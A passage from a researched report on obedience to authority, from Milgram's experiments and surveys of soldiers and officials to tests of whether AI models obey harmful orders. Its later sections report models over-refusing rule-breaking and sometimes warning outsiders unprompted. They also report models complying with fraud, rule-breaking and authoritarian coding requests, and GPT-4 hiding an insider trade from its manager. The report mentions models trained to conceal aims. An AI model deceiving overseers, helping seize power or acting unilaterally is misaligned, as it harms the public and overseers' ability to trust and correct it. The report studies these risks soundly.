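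Burger found that 70% of participants were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. The difference was not statistically significant, according to the science blog The NESS (2008). If 79% of Burger's willing participants had gone on to the end, as in Milgram's version, about 55% of all participants would have reached 450 volts. That is only a guess, since nobody knows whether Milgram's pattern still holds.

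In Burger's replication of Milgram's experiment, seeing an accomplice refuse did not significantly reduce obedience, according to Miller's *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*. Rebellion had reduced obedience in Milgram's version, but he used two rebels, and the second quit only at 210 volts, a level Burger's sessions never reached. One refusal may be too few to persuade others, or people may need more time to act on it. Either way, an official who refuses alone can't count on colleagues to follow.

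In a Polish experiment reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 participants in the usual role pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Obedience up to that level therefore does not seem peculiar to Americans in the early 1960s. The evidence on what people do at higher voltages is much older.

### Why the participants went on

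Milgram argued that people obey because being under authority puts them in an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They still care about doing their duty, but they feel responsible to the person giving orders and not for the results of the orders. This would explain why the assistants were so compliant, since many of them said the man at the switch was responsible.

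The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants in Milgram's experiments continued because they believed the research was worthwhile. On their account, called engaged followership, people obey an authority when they identify with its purpose, in this case scientific progress. They and a colleague asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly a participant in each of 15 versions of the experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where raters expected more identification with the experimenter. But the raters were guessing how people had felt half a century earlier, and moving the experimenter out of the room changes more than how much participants identify with him.

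FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, describes a 2011 study by Burger and two colleagues in which participants complied less as the experimenter's prompts became more forceful. If people were simply submitting to authority, one might expect the fourth prompt, "You have no other choice", to work best. However, only participants who had already resisted three milder prompts heard it. They were the most reluctant participants, so they would probably have complied less whatever the experimenter said.

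Grzyb and Dolinski tested the theory of the agentic state by having some participants teach the learner before examining him. They expected this to lower obedience, and the results partly supported this prediction. But even a clear reduction could be explained by participants feeling either more responsible for the learner or more sympathetic towards him after teaching him.

If people obey because they see themselves as instruments, a usurper can use them once he occupies their superior's office, much as Weber thought impersonal authority allowed. If they obey because they share a purpose, he first has to convince them of one. The officials in Leipzig who added missing names to a deportation list did more than passively follow instructions, which fits the shared-purpose explanation better. But a usurper may not need officials to believe in him personally, because he can appeal to purposes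 they already have, such as paying pensions on time or preventing a civil war.

Both explanations assume that participants thought they were hurting someone. Milgram wrote that nearly all of them did, and on average they rated the painfulness of the last shocks at 13.42 out of 14. But in his follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had thought he probably was. An unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant found that in most versions of the experiment, the firm believers gave weaker shocks on average than the others. If that is right, the headline figure exaggerates how many people would knowingly do serious harm. But participants who had gone to the end had a reason to say afterwards that they had never been fooled, so their answers can't settle the matter.

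Many participants sweated, trembled or laughed uncontrollably, but this distress is poor evidence that they believed the learner was suffering. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) found similar signs of stress in people who gave shocks to a computer-generated woman they knew was not real.

There are also problems with how Milgram ran and reported the experiments. Haslam and colleagues note that in tape recordings the experimenter often went beyond his four prompts, so some participants faced more pressure than the published procedure implies. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behavior, but argues that Milgram reported them selectively to support a bleak view of human nature. The differences in obedience between versions of the experiment are somewhat more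 trustworthy than the 65% obedience rate, because an exaggeration common to all versions would partly cancel out. But the differences would still be distorted if participants found some versions harder to believe than others, as Milgram's notes suggest.

### What soldiers say they would do

Milgram's participants held no office and could walk out after an hour without losing anything, whereas soldiers have sworn an oath, trained to obey and learned that some orders are illegal. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty members of the US armed forces when they would disobey an order from a superior. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood they had a duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. 9% said they would obey any order, according to the researchers' article as quoted in The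 College Fix's *Taking cue from congressional Dems, UMass scholars ponder legality of Trump military*.

OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) dates the survey to the second half of June 2025, when National Guard troops were in Los Angeles during unrest over immigration arrests. This made the question less abstract than it would have been in a quieter year.

Soldiers who recognise the duty to disobey may not act on it. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Soldiers also have to recognise that an order is unlawful. Carpenter and her co-author Geraldine Santoso, writing in Minnesota Lawyer (2025), explain that troops can face prosecution for obeying "manifestly unlawful" orders but have no training in legal nuances. An order to close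 the gates of a parliament is harder to recognise as unlawful than an order to shoot unarmed civilians, because closing the gates could be a sensible security measure in other circumstances. A soldier who sincerely gave the right answer in the survey could still obey an order to close them.

### What Brazilian officials say they would do

*Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed civilian officials in Brazil's federal government in 2017. President Michel Temer had taken over after Congress removed his elected predecessor, a process that many observers considered undemocratic. Most career officials had permanent jobs won through written exams. The researchers invited 26,616 people in 14 ministries and agencies. About 4,000 responded, and about 1,700 of them answered all the questions on motivation and resistance.

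In the survey, officials rated how often they would respond in each of six ways if managers insisted on a policy that the officials were convinced was "against the interest of the public and could cause society significant harm". The table gives the share who chose "often" or "always or almost always".

| Response | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
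| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit if they had to implement it | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately try to disobey and not implement it | 25.1% |
| Privately try to undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

Only 7.5% would rarely or never do any of these things, so most officials would object in some way, but only about a quarter would often disobey. That may be too few to block an order if managers can give the work to someone else. But one person is enough to warn outsiders. If ten officials knew about an order and each independently had a 30.4% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one did would be about 97%. Officials who would not stop an order themselves could still alert a court or a newspaper in time for someone else to stop it.

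Schuster and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as representative, because the response rate was only 15% and respondents were unusually well educated. The bias could go either way. Officials who care about the public interest may have been more likely to respond, but the planning ministry helped run the survey, which may have discouraged some from admitting they would sabotage a policy. The survey also offered only private disobedience, objection and resignation as options, leaving out open refusal, which Brecht and his colleagues chose in 1920.

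Officials who thought managers could easily dismiss them, or who worked under close supervision, were less willing to sabotage a policy. Neither factor was clearly associated with objecting or resigning. The finding about dismissal supports the argument that tenure helps officials resist, though people who feel secure may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

Resistance could also weaken over time as officials leave. Among those who would often quit over a harmful policy, 11% were willing to commit sabotage, compared with 3% of the others. If the first group resigned, the government would lose many of the people most likely to obstruct it.

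The question also let officials decide for themselves what was harmful. The policy could be legal and ordered by a newly elected government. The German officials who obstructed the Weimar Republic's labour laws could have given the same answers as officials determined to defend democracy. The survey therefore measures willingness to resist a superior, which is useful against an incumbent dismantling democracy but dangerous to an honest reformer.

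### Expectations about colleagues

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and Milgram's participants did not have to worry about who would be in power the next day. Real soldiers do worry about the consequences of their actions. Senator Elissa Slotkin said in 2025 that serving troops had told her they feared being held liable for actions such as those in the Caribbean, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). In a coup, the danger to soldiers also depends on which side wins.

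Singh argues that soldiers join whichever side they expect their colleagues to join. If so, a survey that asks each soldier in private whether he would refuse orders cannot predict the outcome. Even if 80% of a garrison said they were willing to refuse, the whole garrison might comply if each soldier expected the others to.

A more useful survey would also ask soldiers how many of their colleagues they expect to refuse. If they guessed 30% when the true figure was 80%, publishing the results might make a coup harder, because soldiers would learn that far more of their colleagues would refuse than they had thought.

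## Tests of whether AI systems obey harmful orders

Researchers can give a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same order as often as they like and change one word at a time. They cannot rerun a coup to test a soldier in this way. If such systems take over officials' work, their responses to orders will partly determine how many people a small group still has to win over to seize power.

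### Dishonest instructions to people and to machines

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between people and language models. In most of its experiments, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each spot they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

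In the first two studies, participants could have a simple program report for them. They cheated much more when they did not have to spell out the cheating:

| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
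| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Milgram's results suggest that a leader who only hints at what they want may get little help from human staff. Software that works towards a target could remove that obstacle, because the leader can set the target without mentioning the method.

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and one for a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents. They earned up to 50 cents for matching what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The machine was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A second game used taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then told an agent how much of it to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can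 increase dishonest behavior* gives the rates at which agents carried out fully dishonest requests:

| Game | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. The gap in the die-roll game remained when people received the instructions written for machines and vice versa, so the wording of the instructions did not cause it.

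Suppose a fraud needs five agents who each decide independently. Based on the die-roll figures, the chance that all five would comply is about 1% for people and about 70% for copies of GPT-4. Copies of one model probably decide less independently than people do, which would raise the 70% figure.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. With no warning against cheating, Llama complied with 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude complied with 98%. The researchers then added one of three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put the warning either in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received.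 The other three models mostly stopped only when the flat prohibition came at the end of the request. In the tax game, milder warnings at the end of the request also worked, except on Llama.

These warnings might restrain a careless or mildly dishonest user. They would do little in a captured ministry, where the new rulers would control the prompts and could leave the warnings out.

The stakes were tiny, and the researchers tested the models in January 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave. The comparison with people is still useful because the models and the people received the same instructions.

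### Refusal depends on what the order looks like

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the three models that carried out 98% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, refused almost every request in a different test. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado asked models for help that would break the law of war. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

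A single obedience rate for a model is nearly meaningless because developers have trained models hard to refuse requests that look atrocious, but much less to refuse petty dishonesty. Most of the work a new regime needs is closer to petty dishonesty. Removing names from an electoral register or stopping a district's pensions involves editing records, and each edit looks minor.

Models also differ greatly in how often they obey harmful orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times in a scenario where a chief executive tells an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times and Grok-4 five times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never obeyed, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. Ten runs of one scenario is a small sample, since a model that would obey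 a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of refusing all ten.

### Authority, pressure and wording

*PAVE* (2026) summarises a 2023 study that repeated Milgram's experiment with GPT-3 and GPT-4. The models, playing the part of participants, gave a stranger escalating shocks when instructed to, as people had in the original experiment.

Such results are hard to interpret because the models' training data contain many descriptions of Milgram's experiment and its outcome. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how much this can matter using Solomon Asch's test of whether people will repeat a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. One OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment. Two Llama models almost never conformed with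 either prompt. A model that obeys in a re-creation of Milgram's experiment may therefore be reproducing a famous result, and could behave quite differently when working in a tax office.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) used a more ordinary setting. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the prompt stated that a state regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, although five models stayed at 100%. Once told that enforcement was weak, some models seem to have treated breaking the rule as a possible expense rather than as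 something forbidden.

Pressure from inside the company had larger effects. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine, a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero. A board policy of cutting costs had an even larger effect. When the employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance by 76 percentage points, averaged over nine kinds of pressure, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. With the instruction, only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely under the deadline.

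However, these pressure tests used a softer version of the rule, which mentioned a regulation "covering purchases over $1k" but didn't order the company to use certified suppliers, so models that chose the cheap toner may sometimes have been interpreting the rule reasonably. The results are stronger evidence that a superior's wishes sway models than that models will knowingly break the law for one.

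Okamoto and colleagues classed 6,743 answers as violations, and in 96% of them the model mentioned the rule it was breaking. Human officials who break rules are seldom so open about it. An independent auditor could catch most such violations by reading the logs, but this safeguard would do little to restrain a ruler who had already abolished the auditor.

It is less clear whether models' compliance depends on who gives the order. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents assigned a lower status complied more often with unsafe requests from higher-status agents. But in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, with no clear difference between an executive's mandate and a remark that "a few people mentioned it casually". If models treat orders as they treated these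 norms, they would be bad at checking whether the person giving an order has the right to give it, which Weber's legal authority requires of officials.

### Requests for help in gaining power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on hundreds of short requests from people who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's.

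| What the user wanted | Refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without anyone losing it | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models were more reluctant to help when more people would lose power, but they still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a user who was refused could switch to another model.

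More refusals would not always be better, because none of the requests involved illegal methods and an opposition party preparing for an election also wants to take power. A model that refused all such requests would favour whoever was already in office. There was weak evidence that the models instead refused users who were already powerful slightly more often than newcomers. Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. A preliminary check on eight models suggested that reasoning makes refusals less common.

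A determined user would keep asking after a refusal. If a model refused an order 90% of the time and its answers varied independently, someone who asked ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting help. A new chat usually starts with no record of the last one, unlike a human official, who remembers having refused and may tell colleagues.

Users can also hide the purpose of a request by dividing up the work. Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, each at six levels of difficulty. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many direct requests for help with authoritarian projects, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused far fewer. At the hardest level, the user asked for an innocent-looking change to a program whose other code plainly served an authoritarian project, and all five models mostly complied. Other language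 models scored the answers, and the author still planned to check a sample against human judgements.

In these tests, the models continued even though the files they were editing contained evidence of what the instructions were for. A junior clerk who receives a routine instruction, by contrast, might not know its purpose.

New rulers also want propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on claims taken from authoritarian states' real influence campaigns abroad, and most models helped at least some of the time. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt, which an operator can set, made 15 of 17 models express more authoritarian views. Without that prompt, models expressed such views much less often in realistic writing tasks than in psychological questionnaires.

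Models can also help a usurper by being too law-abiding. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. A model might therefore refuse to help a citizen get around a junta's decree.

### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and worries that replacing them with AI would remove a check. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself in the same position and to refuse to help, even if the order comes from Anthropic. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that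 power, and whether the attempt is open or relies on secrecy.

This would make Claude something like the officials in Luttwak's most advanced states, who judge an order before carrying it out. But for now Anthropic also tells Claude to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because it does not yet trust the model's judgement enough. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms from a system with millions of users, but it mostly keeps Claude from warning a court or a newspaper, which is one of the most useful things a human official can do.

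OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, commits the company not to let its models be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. It also ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the business or agency that has built a service on the model, and ranks those above the user's. In a government office, instructions from the people running the system would therefore override those from the clerk using it, but OpenAI's prohibitions should still override both. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommended in 2025 that developers put rules against helping with coups into such documents and into their contracts with governments.

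A developer's written rules are evidence of how it wants a model to behave, but the model may not follow them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month after it published the constitution, resisted many direct requests in Free Systems' tests but still edited the authoritarian projects' code.

The rules may also be looser for governments. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges some specialised models do not fully fit it. In 2025 it announced versions for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Fewer refusals are reasonable for an intelligence analyst's work, but outside researchers mostly test the public versions, so the refusal rates they measure may not apply to the government ones. OpenAI says its main prohibitions hold for every deployment.

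Researchers have also trained experimental models to conceal their aims, so a model's good behaviour in a test does not prove that it will behave well once the government is using it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the American agencies that evaluate advanced models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to check whether it favours the president. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

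### Systems that mislead their superiors

A ruler who replaced officials with AI could not count on obedience either. Okamoto and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn used GPT-4 as a trading agent. Pressured by a manager to perform, the model made an illegal insider trade, then hid its reasoning when it reported to the manager. Strong prohibitions in the system prompt made the deception less common but did not end it.

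An AI administration might therefore obey neither the law nor the ruler. This could make a cautious plotter hesitate to depend on one, but it would not reliably protect the public. Brecht refused Kapp's orders in 1920 because Kapp had no right to give them. GPT-4, by contrast, broke the law and misled its manager while pursuing a target, and an agent that does so might deceive a lawful government as easily as a usurper.

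## What governments' present use of AI shows

How a model responds to an improper order matters only if a government has given it work that officials used to do. By late 2026 many governments had begun giving models such work, but public records suggest that AI mostly helped officials with their cases and seldom decided cases alone. The records are not detailed enough to show what share of a ministry's work has moved to software.

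### What the inventories count

Most American federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI "use cases", each one application of AI to one purpose. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 from 56 agencies in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. The real growth may have been smaller, since CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 for 2024, which would make the increase 69%. That figure probably comes from a later version of the 2024 list, after more agencies had reported.

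US federal agencies had piloted or fully deployed only about half of the 3,611 AI use cases they had listed, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Common uses include recognising text, finding patterns in data, summarising documents, making predictions and running chatbots. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 367. A high count is poor evidence of power over citizens, since NASA does not pay pensions or arrest people.

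Some government software assists the official who decides a claim, for example by summarising the claimant's medical file, and some makes the decision itself. Many systems fall in between. A model may rank claims by their risk of fraud and leave the decision to an investigator. If she has two minutes for each claim and cannot see the reasons for the ranking, she will probably follow it in most cases. Under federal rules, agencies are supposed to mark a use of AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. But agencies classify their own systems, and they may not know how often their staff overrule the software.

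The list also has large gaps. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, lets agencies report ordinary commercial products together instead of one by one, so a thousand clerks could start using the same chatbot without changing the total much. The rules also exempt the Defense Department, whose staff would matter most in a coup.

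The Netherlands keeps better records of government AI use than most countries, but they are also incomplete. Its Court of Audit found in 2024 that 70 central government organisations were using or testing 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the government's public algorithm register.

Inventories of AI also miss older software that decides cases by fixed rules. When a Dutch speed camera photographs a number plate, a computer can look up the owner and send a fine before any official sees the case.

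### Officials who judge cases and designers who decide in advance

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied Dutch traffic fines and student grants in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with the applicant and judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters the facts into a program that limits the answers the official can give. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer the public's questions.

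Discretion moves to the lawyers and programmers who turn the law into code. If a statute gives a larger grant to students who live away from home, the lawyers and programmers have to decide in advance whether a student who goes home every weekend qualifies.

Such a system can make an administration follow rules more strictly. It cannot take a bribe, and its designers could require a legal ground for every pension the ministry stops, which would restrain the minister as well as her clerks. But the minister would need far fewer people to change the system. The clerk who once held a file until someone named the statute would never see it. A programmer told to write the change could raise the same objection, but the minister could give the work to another programmer.

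### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and assumed the person had earned that amount in each fortnight on benefits.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. To avoid the debt, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

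The automated system came to process about 20,000 such discrepancies a week, roughly as many as staff had previously investigated in a year. The government used averaging to unlawfully claim at least A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

Several people objected. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was taking money people did not owe. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so each ruling helped only one person and no higher court had to consider the whole scheme. The scheme ended only after the government conceded a test case in the Federal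 Court in November 2019.

A clerk who thought a debt was wrong could at most correct that debt, while the system went on producing thousands more. Under the old manual process, a tenth of the clerks might have prevented about a tenth of the false debts by refusing to use averaging. But the objections also failed because senior officials kept the scheme running despite knowing of the legal doubts.

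Officials played a larger part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small error. From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which applications to check, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who checked the high-risk applications received no explanation of the scores. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

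Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the benefits agency, wrote in March 2017 that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, so it protected nobody. The National Ombudsman also criticised the agency that year. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so an official who followed the law as judges then read it would have helped to ruin innocent families.

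### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private companies build most of the advanced AI that governments use, so even if AI replaces the clerks who would have carried out an order, the supplier might refuse the order. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms barred the Defense Department from using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

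Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also argued that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that position, arguing that the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

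On 27 February, after Anthropic had refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
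| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The two courts also drew different conclusions from Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court counted such refusals as evidence that Claude might fail during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin in California noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

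The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

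### Whether a supplier can act as a check

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted, because OpenAI announced its own deal soon after the talks broke down. A government with several suppliers needs only one to agree. If there were five suppliers and each had an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be 17%. Punishing the first to refuse could lower that chance further. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

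A supplier has more bargaining power when its product is much better than the alternatives. In April, while the dispute continued, Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model, according to news reports that Lin cites.

The restrictions were also hard to enforce. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The company could influence only the next version, through training. The appeals court thought this influence mattered because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A supplier in this position might restrain a government dismantling democracy over several years and several versions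 of a model, but it could do almost nothing about a two-day coup unless it had already trained the model to refuse.

Suppliers would be a stronger check on a coup if they could switch off deployed models. This would also create a new danger, because a company could disable the army's software during a lawful defence against a coup, and voters cannot remove the company's executives.

The dispute also provides evidence about how officials respond to orders. Trump gave his order in a social media post at 3:47 on a Friday afternoon. That day, the federal personnel office blocked Claude, and the agency that runs government purchasing announced it was suspending access. Six months later, Lin held that these two agencies and six other civilian ones had acted unlawfully. The agencies had argued that they were doing "internal IT housekeeping". Many officials probably saw it that way, since changing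 software is a routine task and the order came from a lawfully elected president. Some Pentagon staff, who found Claude better than the alternatives, were slower to comply. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes one official as saying that staff were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

### How quickly a leader could redirect an automated state

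In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that civil servants slow political change because they are numerous and usually outlast presidents. A new policy has little effect until civil servants change what they do. If AI replaced them, a leader could change the state's behaviour at once, for example by altering one prompt so that a welfare programme favoured one group over another. Schneier and Sanders accept that an elected government could use the same speed to do what voters had asked for.

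The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude suggests that automated systems can be hard to change. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, so the contractor Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

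The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to move off Anthropic, a deadline that passed on 2 September. On 11 September, it was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Finishing in October would take about seven months from the decision, which is faster than Saunders expected but far from immediate. The Treasury had removed Claude within about a week.

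These findings do not contradict Schneier and Sanders's main concern, because replacing a system is different from giving it new instructions. Removing Claude meant rebuilding and recertifying software, but a leader who wants an existing system to reject more claims from one district may need only someone with permission to change its settings. The difficulty of replacing the system restrains him only if it refuses the instruction. If it complies, that difficulty may help him, since the next government will inherit software it cannot quickly replace.

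Suppose 2,000 caseworkers handle a benefit and a leader orders them to cut off his opponents. If 10% refuse, 200 people could warn a court or a newspaper. Now suppose software handles the benefit and any one of five engineers can change its instructions alone. Even if each engineer independently has a 90% chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will agree. Present systems rarely give engineers this much control over a whole benefit, because officials still make many decisions. But Robodebt shows that a government can automate one harmful step and leave the rest to people.

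The leaders in all these cases held office lawfully, so the cases are better evidence about executive aggrandisement than about coups. They cannot show whether programmers would change a system for a general who had just arrested the minister, or whether the system would accept his authority.

Present AI would probably do little for a general in the first hours of a coup. It can help soldiers analyse intelligence and choose targets, but it cannot replace the troops who have to surround a parliament. In Seoul in December 2024, troops moved slowly enough for lawmakers to vote to lift martial law. Automation could help the general more in the following weeks. Software that could do officials' work would have made the 2021 strike by Myanmar's state employees much less disruptive for the army, but the systems in the US government's AI inventory mostly help staff who still have to come to work.

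## Arguments about advanced AI, coups and permanent rule

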